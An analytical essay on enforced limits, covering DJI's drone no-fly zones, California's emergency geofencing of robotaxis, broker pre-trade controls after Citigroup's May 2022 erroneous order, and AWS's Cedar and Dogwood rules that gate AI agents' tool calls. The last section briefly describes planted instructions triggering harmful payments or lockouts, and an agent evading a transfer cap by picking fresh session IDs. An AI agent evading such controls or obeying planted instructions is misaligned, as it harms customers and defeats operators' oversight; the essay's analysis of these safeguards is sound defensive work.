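No law required any of this. Senator Chuck Schumer had introduced a bill to make geofencing mandatory on every drone sold in America, but it stalled. Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer who works on drones, suggested to Leswing that the industry's own measures might hold off harsher legislation. A former member of a counter-drone team, writing in Commercial UAV News, calls the zones a good business decision, because drones that endanger other aircraft are bad for sales. The zones can be a good idea even if the motive is commercial, but that motive means DJI could drop them when its interests or its view of the rules changed.

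On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its own map with FAA data in its US apps. Restricted Zones, where the apps had blocked flight, became Enhanced Warning Zones, where the pilot gets an alert but can dismiss it and fly on.

DJI argues mainly that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight. The company also says that aviation authorities now publish their own zones, and that Remote ID, a system that lets authorities identify drones in the air, makes it easier to catch offenders. DJI had begun making the same change in the UK and several EU countries in January 2024, starting with countries whose official maps met the technical standards, such as Belgium, Germany and France. The EU's 2019 product rules required several classes of drone to warn the pilot of a likely breach, but did not require them to refuse to fly.

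The update replaced DJI's map with the FAA's and replaced refusals with warnings. DJI's case for the first change is much stronger, because the FAA is responsible for American airspace and DJI had no public mandate to close any of it. But DJI could have adopted the FAA's map and still refused flights. The pilot's legal responsibility does not by itself justify the switch to warnings, since an F-16 pilot is responsible for not hitting the ground and Auto GCAS intervenes anyway. A better argument for warnings, which DJI does not make, is that the drone cannot check who has FAA authorisation, so refusals would stop some lawful flights.

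In effect, DJI replaced prevention with the threat of punishment. DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) notes that violators risk heavy fines or prison, particularly if they interfere with emergency crews. The warning may be enough for pilots who don't know about a zone, so the change matters most for those who see it and ignore it.

The writer in Commercial UAV News agrees that pilots are responsible for checking the airspace, and notes that the old zones never made a flight impossible, since a pilot could get an unlock code or use a software or hardware hack. The writer still valued the zones because they delayed pilots. Dozens of times, the counter-drone team detected a DJI drone in protected airspace while its pilot switched the equipment off and on, trying to work out why the motors would not start. This gave police time to find the pilot before takeoff. The writer predicts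 more incidents without the takeoff blocks, and doubts that Remote ID can make up for their loss, because the technology has limits and many older drones probably don't comply.

This is good evidence that the refusals stopped some flights, at least for a while. It doesn't show how many more incidents removing them would cause. Neither the writer nor DJI gives figures for incidents or flights.

The best-known incident of that month doesn't settle the question either. A DJI Mini hit a "Super Scooper" firefighting aircraft over a wildfire in Los Angeles and caused significant damage, but this happened a few days before the update, so the end of the refusals can't have caused it. If anything, the collision counts against the old system, which did not prevent the flight. It also shows how much can depend on a temporary zone.

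### California's emergency orders

Driverless cars in California already operate within a permanent boundary. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulation *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company tells the DMV where its cars will drive and certifies that they cannot drive themselves anywhere else. The DMV then decides whether to approve the application. Adding an area requires an amended application and normally at least 25,000 more miles of testing.

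That process is too slow for an emergency such as a building fire. The state legislature passed AB 1777 after repeated incidents in which driverless cars stopped in the road and would not move. The governor signed it on 27 September 2024 (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets*, 2024), and its emergency rules took effect on 1 July 2026.

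If gas leaks at an intersection, a dispatcher may want driverless cars to keep out of the surrounding two blocks for an hour. *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), whose text AGORA reproduces, allows dispatchers, police officers and other first responders to issue an "emergency geofencing message". They can send it by any common means of communication and identify the place by address, intersection or coordinates. The message must include an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and the official can extend it later.

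The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The company decides how the direction reaches the cars and how they find their way out.

An official who wants to use the system must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days to provide the information needed to send messages. A fire department that has never notified the company may have the legal power to close a street to driverless cars but not know where to send the order.

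The order also requires an emergency, which the law defines as a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. The gas leak clearly qualifies. Earlier versions of the bill were more specific. One version, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777*, listed grounds such as a collision or an obstacle in the road. In May 2024 the Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024) still described the orders as a way to keep cars out of construction zones and road closures, but planned roadworks do not seem to fit the final definition.

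### What the two-minute limit covers

The two-minute deadline is for the company to send an instruction, and the regulations set no deadline for the cars to leave. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* shows that the first draft was stricter, prohibiting driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that issued the message allowed them back. The final version only requires the company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for the stated time. According to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the draft went beyond the law, and the department agreed.

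Suppose the company sends the instruction 90 seconds after the gas leak message, but fire engines have blocked the street and five cars cannot get out. Under the draft, all five would have been operating in a prohibited area, but under the final rule the company has complied. That is fair to the company, which had no way to move the cars. But the dispatcher wanted an empty street, and a check against the specification would show no violation.

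The edit also changed what happens if no official acts. The draft kept the zone closed until an official reopened it. The final version lets the order expire unless an official extends it, so if the leak takes three hours to fix and nobody renews the one-hour order, the cars may return before the repair is done.

The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), at first describes a stronger rule than the one the DMV adopted. It states that cars already in the zone must exit and no others may enter. Further down, it correctly describes the duty as one to direct the fleet within two minutes. A fire chief who read only the first description might expect more from an order than the regulations require.

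### Penalties and recourse

AB 1777 and the regulations set no fine for ignoring an emergency order, but the DMV can act against the company's permit. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) explains that under the 2018 regulations the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Now it can also reduce the fleet, the hours or the area of operation, or require a person in the car. These smaller penalties are probably more useful, because a regulator may hesitate to shut down a whole service over one missed order.

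The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it could finish investigating. The company can request a hearing within five days, and the department must provide one within 21 days. The measure stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or a staff member the director appoints, conducts the hearing. A company can also have a restriction lifted by submitting data showing that it has fixed the problem.

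These procedures all concern the permit. The regulations give neither the company nor a passenger whose ride is cancelled a way to challenge the zone itself. This seems acceptable for a one-hour zone, since the emergency would be over before anyone could hold a hearing. It is harder to defend if an official keeps extending the order, and AB 1777 sets no maximum duration.

### Blackouts, fireworks and freeways

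An emergency order works only if the company receives it and the cars can move. On 20 December 2025, before the new rules applied, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and both conditions were in doubt. Cars from Waymo, the state's main robotaxi company, stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a later hearing, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve stalled cars by hand at least 63 times.

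The rules that took effect in July address the phone calls by requiring companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Geofencing would have helped less, because an order to avoid the area could have kept more cars from arriving but could not have moved the ones that had already stalled.

Three days after the rules took effect, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks and blocked it for hours (KQED, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that regulating for typical conditions was no longer enough. An emergency order may not have been lawful at first, because the city had planned the fireworks, though the jam itself may have been unexpected.

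There is little evidence about the orders. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026) reported in late July that nobody had yet issued one. That report deserves limited weight because the same article mistakenly treats the two minutes as a deadline for the cars to have left.

In September 2026 the governor signed SB 1246, which goes further and takes effect in July 2028. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), companies will have to give emergency officials a way to shut down or move cars remotely. They will also face fines of up to $10,000 for each car that blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician. The larger fine depends on whether the car is still in the way, which is closer to what the dispatcher cares about. KQED reports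 that a proposed federal bill would give officials across the country a process for emergency geofencing.

On 17 November 2026 the DMV redrew Waymo's permanent boundary, barring the company's cars from the state's freeways as an imminent hazard (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo connected the order with recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Ting's office had once expected emergency geofencing to cover construction zones, among other places. No one can know whether that broader version of emergency geofencing would have prevented these encounters, but a ban on every freeway in the state is a much blunter limit than a fence around one set of roadworks.

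### Who can withdraw the rule

DJI set restricted zones in public airspace on its own authority. Its customers could accept the zones or buy another drone. People on the ground and in passing aircraft benefited from the zones but had no say when DJI created them or when it stopped blocking flights in them. Since January 2025, the zones on DJI's American map have come from a public authority, which makes them more legitimate, but the drones no longer enforce them.

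California's elected legislature passed a law that lets dispatchers draw zones, but only in emergencies. This is a stronger basis for authority than a company's business judgement. However, the law justifies the power to draw zones better than it justifies any particular zone, which may depend on how one tired person interprets a confusing scene. The dispatcher also relies on a private company to pass on the order.

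Public rules can also be removed. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech reports that the Teamsters union has promised to challenge the 2026 regulations in court, that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn them, and that federal law may override some of their vehicle design requirements. Removing California's emergency zones would take a court ruling, legislation, or at least a public rulemaking, whereas DJI ended its refusals with an app update.

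## Trading limits and the Citigroup order of May 2022

The law in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union requires a broker's orders to pass automatic checks before they reach a stock exchange, but it lets the broker set most of the limits. On 2 May 2022, Citigroup's London broker sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake. Its software enforced the fixed limits it had, but none of them applied to the total value of the sale.

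### Why the checks come before the trade

In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives an example of the danger of a malfunctioning trading program. A trading program can place more than 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctions and repeatedly orders 300 shares at $20 each, then at 1,000 orders a second it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million if staff take two minutes to notice.

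The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, to stop such orders before they leave the broker. The rule ended "naked" access, in which brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity with no filter in between. It makes mediation a legal duty by requiring the broker's controls to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit limit for a customer or capital limit for the broker itself, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. One commenter wanted brokers to count only completed trades towards the limits, but the SEC required them to count orders as they go out, because exposure can build up too quickly.

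The SEC set no dollar figures, because brokers and their customers differ too much. It expects each broker to study a customer's finances and trading patterns, choose a limit, record the reasons and keep the limit under review. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Checks have to be stricter when they use less information. Suppose a customer has a total limit of $1 million across five exchanges, and the broker checks orders separately at each. The SEC then allows $200,000 per exchange, because no check includes the customer's orders on the other exchanges. The broker therefore refuses a $300,000 order on one exchange even if the customer orders nothing on the others and is far below the total limit.

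The UK and EU rules share a text, RTS 6, which lists more of the checks. Article 15 requires limits on an order's price, value and volume, and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on. The value limit must stop "uncommonly large" orders, but the firm decides what counts as uncommonly large.

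Trading software enforces these limits with hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, or soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss, like the warnings in DJI's drone app.

### 58 million in the wrong field

Two British regulators investigated the events of 2 May, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of large financial firms. Each gives its account in its own *Final Notice* (2024).

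A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the resulting risk, a trader planned to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order-entry software accepted either a cash value or a number of units of an index, and the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. One unit cost about $7,684, so the software prepared orders to sell 349 stocks in 13 countries, worth $444 billion in total. (Multiplying the two numbers gives nearer $446 billion, but both regulators use $444 billion.)

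Missing price data then hid the mistake. The field the trader used to check the basket's value should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields on the screen showed the true total.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA attributes 65 of them to hard blocks, which leaves 646 from soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, without reading the whole list. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, showed only that the total could not be found. A final window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and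 the trader clicked "OK".

The orders went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day according to the usual pattern of trading. At 09:07 the trader checked a separate risk screen, expecting a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion, and found a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing rapidly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. By then the firm had sold 24 times the intended amount, and it went on to lose $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales.

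Two monitoring teams failed to catch the error. One, covering for absent colleagues, did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and called other desks to find out why the market had fallen. The other team's software had filtered out most of the alerts about suspended orders, and the team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

The instruction to sell $444 billion of shares was a human error, and the algorithm that executed the resulting orders worked as designed. The same checks also apply to orders that algorithms generate, because they test an order's price, size and frequency regardless of its source. In May 2021, Citigroup's systems generated about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and more than a million in total, before staff stopped them. Staff had asked for some redundant checks to be removed, and a software bug had also disabled the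 one that catches repeated orders, so the firm had a suitable rule that its software was not applying.

### Where the $444 billion went

The FCA follows the basket through the firm's systems:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
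| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The amount "blocked" depends on which orders are counted. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion, and the seven refused orders bring this to $255 billion. The law firm Linklaters, in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, says automated systems blocked 95 percent of the basket, which is roughly right if one includes the suspended orders, though those had already begun to trade. Of the 284 accepted orders, 283 sold some shares, so the $1.4 billion in sales did not come only from the 42 that were not suspended.

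The last two rows add up to $187.6 billion, not $189 billion. The difference matches the $1.4 billion sold, which may explain it, although the FCA does not say so. The 65 hard-block warnings outnumber the 58 blocked orders, probably because seven orders broke two limits at once.

### The limit that London did not have

The order-entry system had hard blocks on any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and both worked. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million each. Because the blocks did not limit the combined value of orders, a basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without any order exceeding $2 billion. The payments gate that allowed $500 to each of twenty recipients also lacked a limit on the total.

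Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022, but the firm had never extended the block to London. Both regulators conclude that it would have prevented the incident. This assumes that the block would have had a total to compare with its limit, although the soft block on the same quantity had none. The final window displayed a total moments later, so the software could probably have calculated one in time. A designer can also make a hard block reject any basket whose value it cannot determine.

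London also had a hard block on orders larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading volume. It covered orders sent directly to exchanges but not those sent through the firm's algorithms. The FCA says this block, too, would have stopped the whole basket.

This was a failure of specification, so testing whether the existing blocks worked would have found nothing wrong. The PRA criticises the firm for testing its systems one at a time instead of following trades through all of them. Sending an absurdly large basket through the whole chain would probably have revealed the problem, because staff would have seen the software accept an order nobody wanted.

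Citigroup had some warning in August 2020, when its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders in the region overrode soft blocks appropriately, and that mistaken orders might disrupt the market. The PRA wrote to firms that same month about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades.

### How high to set a limit

A low limit stops legitimate trades. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to transfer a holding from another bank, which required matching orders to buy and sell 1.5 times the stock's average daily volume. A hard block at 95 percent of daily volume would have stopped this genuine request. The exchange rejected the orders because they exceeded its own limit of €20 million. Staff then split the purchase in two, but only the first part went through before the market closed, without the matching sale. The price jumped, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

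A very high trading limit stops few orders. In *Market Access Controls*, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes a firm that set its limit at 500 percent of a stock's average daily volume. An order for four times that average would have passed.

Even the $4 billion cap on baskets is fairly loose. If a trader typed 500,000 into the units field at the same index price, the resulting $3.8 billion basket would pass, although it would be more than twice what Citigroup sold on 2 May. A $1 billion cap would catch this mistake but might also stop genuine trades, since the client's request that morning had by itself created an exposure of over $1 billion.

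Traders learn to ignore soft blocks. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk dismissed a warning that had revealed a real software fault, explaining that problems with market data made such warnings frequent. On 2 May 2022, one line giving the basket's true value would have been more useful than the other 710 warning lines.

Limits also go out of date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA says it would have suspended more at 5 percent.

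Article 15 lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. A low limit therefore delays a genuine order instead of preventing it, which is a good reason for a firm to set hard blocks lower than it otherwise would. In the last minutes before a market closes, however, a delay may have the same effect as a refusal.

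### What regulators now expect

Linklaters concludes from the two notices that regulators expect hard blocks on the total value of a basket, the value of each order within it, the size of an order relative to average daily volume, and the price. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had adopted the $4 billion cap in London, cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, and extended the volume limit to orders that go through its algorithms.

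ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, gives more detail in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance. It treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. Dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order. Retyping might well have exposed the mistake of 2 May.

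ESMA still lets the firm choose the values of its limits, but wants risk and compliance staff to help set them. Citigroup's record supports involving them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the business changed a limit in their quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised the limit.

ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. They found that most firms used the controls, but that practices varied and were not always robust. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten trading firms and found that all had adequate pre-trade controls. At some, however, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. The review does not publish the firms' thresholds,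 so outsiders cannot judge whether they are sensible.

ESMA notes that the EU's trading rules do not specifically mention AI, and that the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. Firms that trade with AI must apply the same pre-trade controls as other algorithmic traders. ESMA is particularly concerned that many small recalibrations may add up to a major change in a model's behaviour without triggering a new test. A hard block would still stop an order above its limit, but that limit may no longer suit the model's behaviour.

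### Firms that write their own limits

The SEC would not let customers control the limits on their own orders, because a customer would in effect be policing itself. The same objection applies to a broker trading with its own money, as Citigroup was on 2 May. A broker has a strong reason to avoid large mistakes and knows its business better than a regulator does, but its mistakes can also harm others. Citigroup lost $48 million, and anyone else who sold European shares in those minutes may have received a worse price. A firm that considers only its own losses will tend to set its limits too high, so Article 15 also requires firms to take account of their orders' effect on the market.

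Exchanges add a second layer of limits, which the broker does not choose. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires them to run their own checks on the price, value and volume of orders. But Citigroup's algorithm had split the sale into small pieces, so no exchange could see the total, and only Citigroup could enforce a cap on the whole basket.

A single limit set by a regulator for every firm would work badly, since $4 billion may be reasonable for Citigroup but too high to constrain a small broker. It seems better to make each firm justify its own limits to a supervisor before an accident happens. FINRA found one firm that had given traders at an affiliate a combined limit of several billion dollars and could produce no data to justify it.

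The rules required "appropriate" limits without giving a figure, and the regulators judged Citigroup's $2 billion limit too high only after it had failed. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised it. The law thus requires limits that stop bad orders in advance, but relies largely on penalties to make firms set those limits well.

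## Tool-call rules for AI agents: a company's policy document turned into code

A company that lets an AI agent issue refunds or move money needs limits on the agent, and often already has them in documents written for human staff. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells software that uses a language model to translate such documents into code, and a gateway that applies the code to every request the agent sends through it. The gateway follows the code exactly, but translating the document means settling questions it left open. In AWS's example of a bank, the answer to one such question can determine whether a customer may make a $1,000 transfer.

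The product is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, or AgentCore Policy for short. It has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

### Permit, forbid and default denial

The language model inside an agent requests a tool, such as `issue_refund`, with arguments such as the account and the amount. Other software then runs the tool, so the model cannot move money by itself. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, two AWS scientists argue that controls belong at this handover, and they advise companies to treat the model as an untrusted actor. The AgentCore gateway sits between the agent and its tools. An enforcement engine checks each request against rules written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for access control.

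A Cedar rule starts with `permit` or `forbid`, followed by who it applies to, which action it covers and under what conditions. The engine combines the rules like this:

$$\text{allow} \iff \text{at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule matches.}$$

The gateway blocks every tool call if the rulebook is empty. It also blocks any call that matches a `forbid` rule, no matter how many `permit` rules match too. The order of the rules makes no difference.

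AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a bank whose customer-service agent can issue refunds. One rule permits refunds of up to $2,500 between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC. Another forbids refunds above $500 unless a supervisor has approved that charge in the last 30 minutes. Suppose the agent requests an $800 refund at 10:30. The first rule matches, but without an approval the second matches too, so the gateway refuses. An approval for a different charge does not count, because the rule compares charge numbers. With the right approval, the refund goes through. The gateway refuses a $3,000 refund even with that approval, because no rule permits a refund that large.

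Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests. This makes it fast, and it also lets a program called Cedar Analysis convert rules into mathematical formulas and prove facts about every possible request. For example, it can detect that a rule requiring a customer to be both Gold and Platinum will never permit anything. It can also compare an old rulebook with a new one. In one of AWS's examples, a company excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts, then edits the exclusion so that it covers only orders above 200 units. The analysis correctly reports that the new rules are more permissive, even though the added condition makes them look stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items was denied the discount under the old rules and receives it under the new ones.

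All of these proofs are about the rules themselves. If one rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for them, the analysis can show that the second cancels the first. Someone at the company still has to work out which rule was the mistake.

NVIDIA is also adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for AI agents. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) lists the ability to compare policies automatically among the reasons.

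### A database read followed by an email

Cedar evaluates each request on its own, but some rules concern the order of requests. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a company database and then emails someone outside the company. Neither step breaks a rule alone, and an agent that prepares reports for clients may need to do both, but doing one after the other may leak confidential data.

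Suppose the agent asks to send a supplier a file called `report.pdf`. The request can be identical whether the agent has just read customer records or a public price list, so a rule that depends only on the request must treat the two cases alike. Allowing the email could leak customer records, and blocking it could stop a harmless report. Removing the agent's access to email or the database would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from doing its job.

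Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of the agent's whole path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken so far:

$$\pi(\text{agent},\ \text{path so far},\ \text{proposed action},\ \text{state of the organisation}) \in [0,1].$$

The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but its argument for using the path doesn't depend on experiments because it follows from the two identical requests.

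Dogwood, an open-source language that AWS released in August 2026, adds conditions on the path to Cedar. Its conditions have yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. The gateway keeps a history of each session, which is a series of requests that share an ID, and a Dogwood rule can refer to earlier events in that history. With the names shortened, a rule against the leak could look like this:

```
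forbid (principal, action == "send_external_email", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h "read_customer_data"::request
};
```

The condition is true if the agent requested customer data in the past 24 hours. It checks for the request, not the response, because the gateway records a tool's response a short time after the tool finishes. A rule that depended on the response might miss an email the agent sent immediately.

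This rule is both stricter and looser than "do not leak customer data". It blocks an email about lunch if the agent looked up a customer that morning. It also allows an email containing customer data if the agent has kept the data in its memory for more than a day. *Temporal policies*, AWS's documentation for the product, gives 24 hours as the maximum window.

The same kind of condition can help guard against planted instructions. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) mentions tool calls that are safe on their own but may be harmful after the agent has read from an untrusted source. For instance, a company could forbid payments for the rest of the session once the agent has opened a web page.

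A path can also run through several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm where an information barrier is supposed to separate an advisory agent from a trading agent. The advisory agent reads confidential data about a deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent may stay within its own permissions even though their combined actions breach the barrier. A Dogwood rule could catch this only if the history it uses includes both agents' actions.

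InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that rules with conditions on history lose Cedar's formal analysis, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Evaluating these rules can also take longer as the history grows.

AWS's plans for Dogwood include rules about what must eventually happen, such as a confirmation after every payment. Ray's theorem about irreversible actions implies that a gateway could report a missing confirmation but could not enforce such a rule without also blocking some payments that would have been confirmed.

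### Four transfers under a $50,000 cap

Another rule in AWS's bank example blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. Suppose that within an hour, in a single session, the agent requests transfers of $20,000, $25,000, $10,000 and $1,000, waiting for each to finish before requesting the next. Let $a$ be the amount of the proposed transfer and $S$ the set of earlier transfers that count towards the total. The gateway should refuse if

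$$a + \sum_{i \in S} a_i > 50{,}000.$$

The first two transfers bring the total to $45,000, and the gateway allows them. The third would bring it to $55,000, so the gateway blocks it. The result for the fourth, which is for $1,000, depends on whether $S$ includes the blocked transfer. If $S$ counts attempts, the total is $56,000 and the gateway blocks the fourth transfer too. If $S$ counts only completed transfers, the total is $46,000 and the gateway allows it.

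The bank's document uses the word "transferred" without specifying whether attempted transfers count toward the cap. The model that translated the document wrote a rule that counts them. AWS calls this the safer reading for a cap and advises the bank to write down which reading it intends.

Counting refused requests toward the total is safer against overspending, but it can also block legitimate transfers. If the agent mistakenly requests $200,000 instead of $20,000, the gateway refuses the request but keeps the $200,000 in the total. It will then refuse every transfer in that session for the next 12 hours, although no money has moved. An attacker who could plant one instruction in the agent's reading material could cause this on purpose.

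Counting only completed transfers has a worse flaw. InfoQ repeats an AWS example in which three $2,000 transfers arrive at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. None has finished, so the completed total is zero at each check and the rule allows all three. For a similar reason, the SEC made brokers count orders as they go out.

Another, simpler coding mistake is to use a plain sum over responses, which leaves out the current request because it has no response yet. Dogwood includes the current request when a rule sums requests. The table shows what each version would do.

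| Transfer | Attempts count | Completed transfers count, plus the current request | Plain sum of completed transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | allow (total $20,000) | allow (total $20,000) | allow (total $0) |
| $25,000 | allow (total $45,000) | allow (total $45,000) | allow (total $20,000) |
| $10,000 | refuse (total $55,000) | refuse (total $55,000) | allow (total $45,000) |
| $1,000 | refuse (total $56,000) | allow (total $46,000) | refuse (total $55,000) |

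The version in the last column allows $55,000 to go out and then refuses even the smallest transfer. It is valid code, and someone skimming it might well mistake it for the cap in the document.

AWS's descriptions of Dogwood also seem inconsistent about the fourth transfer. In the post about the bank, every call the agent issued counts, including those the gateway refused. But according to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the gateway records a `request` event for "each authorized request" and an `error` event when it refuses one. Taken literally, this means the refused $10,000 would not count, so the rule AWS generated would allow the $1,000.

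That behaviour would arguably suit the bank best. A transfer would count as soon as the gateway approved it, so simultaneous transfers could not slip through, and a refused transfer would not lock the customer out. A bank that cares about the difference should run the four transfers through a test gateway.

The cap also applies to each session separately, which the bank's sentence doesn't include, so a customer with two sessions could move $100,000 in 12 hours. AWS warns that a determined caller can get around limits of this kind, because the caller chooses the session ID and can restart the count by choosing a new one. This may be acceptable if the bank's own software assigns the IDs, but if the agent can choose them, the cap offers little protection against an agent that is trying to evade it.

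Routine maintenance can also reset the total. When an administrator adds or changes any rule that depends on history, the gateway ends the active sessions, and new sessions start with an empty history. A customer who had moved $45,000 by noon could move another $50,000 in the afternoon if an administrator edited an unrelated refund rule in between.

### From prose to code

AWS's translation has four steps. A language model first splits the document into small rules that the gateway could enforce separately. It then sets aside the rules that Dogwood cannot express. Next, it writes Dogwood code for the rest, using a list of the agent's tools with their inputs and outputs. Finally, a conventional program checks whether the code is valid and whether every name in it exists in that list. If the code fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

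The sorting comes early so that the model doesn't have to produce code for every sentence. If it did, it might turn a rule that can't be expressed in code into something that passes the final test but enforces the wrong thing.

AWS gives an example for each of its four grounds for setting a rule aside:

- "Agents should always act in the customer's best financial interest" has no condition that the gateway can test on a particular action.
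- A rule to redact Social Security numbers before storing a note asks the gateway to change a request, but it can only allow or refuse one.
- A ban on wire transfers at weekends and on federal bank holidays needs a calendar, which Dogwood does not have.
- A limit of ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions needs more history than the gateway uses.

The last two are limits of the current product, and AWS could remove them. The first is not a limit of this kind, and it may be the most important duty in the document. AWS suggests handling it through the agent's instructions, evaluations and training, none of which can stop a particular action. The resulting rules strictly enforce refund hours but leave the customer's interests to the model's judgement. This is probably unavoidable with rules of this kind, but a manager who hears that the company has "put its policy into code"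 should know that the code leaves this duty out.

Some rules are translated into code with a compromise. For example, the bank wants to reject any dispute description that contains a Social Security number, and the generated code uses a separate content check that returns a confidence score. The bank's document gave no threshold for that score, so the translation used the default of 0.2.

The model also has to choose between `permit` and `forbid`. The bank's document prohibits transfers unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for the same account within 15 minutes. The model translated this prohibition into a rule that *permits* transfers after verification. The two currently have the same effect because the gateway refuses anything that no rule permits. But if an administrator later adds a rule that permits all transfers below $100, unverified callers could make those transfers,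 because one matching `permit` is enough. A `forbid` rule would still block them. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends `forbid` for restrictions that nobody should be able to override, and the identity check appears to be one.

Units can cause a bigger error. The generated refund rule compares the tool's `amount` with 2,500, which is right if `amount` is in dollars. If it is in cents, the code is still valid, but the limit is $25.

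Validation can show that a rule is well formed and refers to real tools, but AWS states that "it doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant". The document's owner must judge that. To help, the software returns each generated rule next to the sentence it came from.

AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, a reference page for developers, also recommends a trial in log-only mode, in which the engine records its decisions but blocks nothing. A trial would expose the error about cents almost at once, because the log would fill with refusals of ordinary refunds. It would not expose the problem with attempts and completed transfers until a customer went over the cap.

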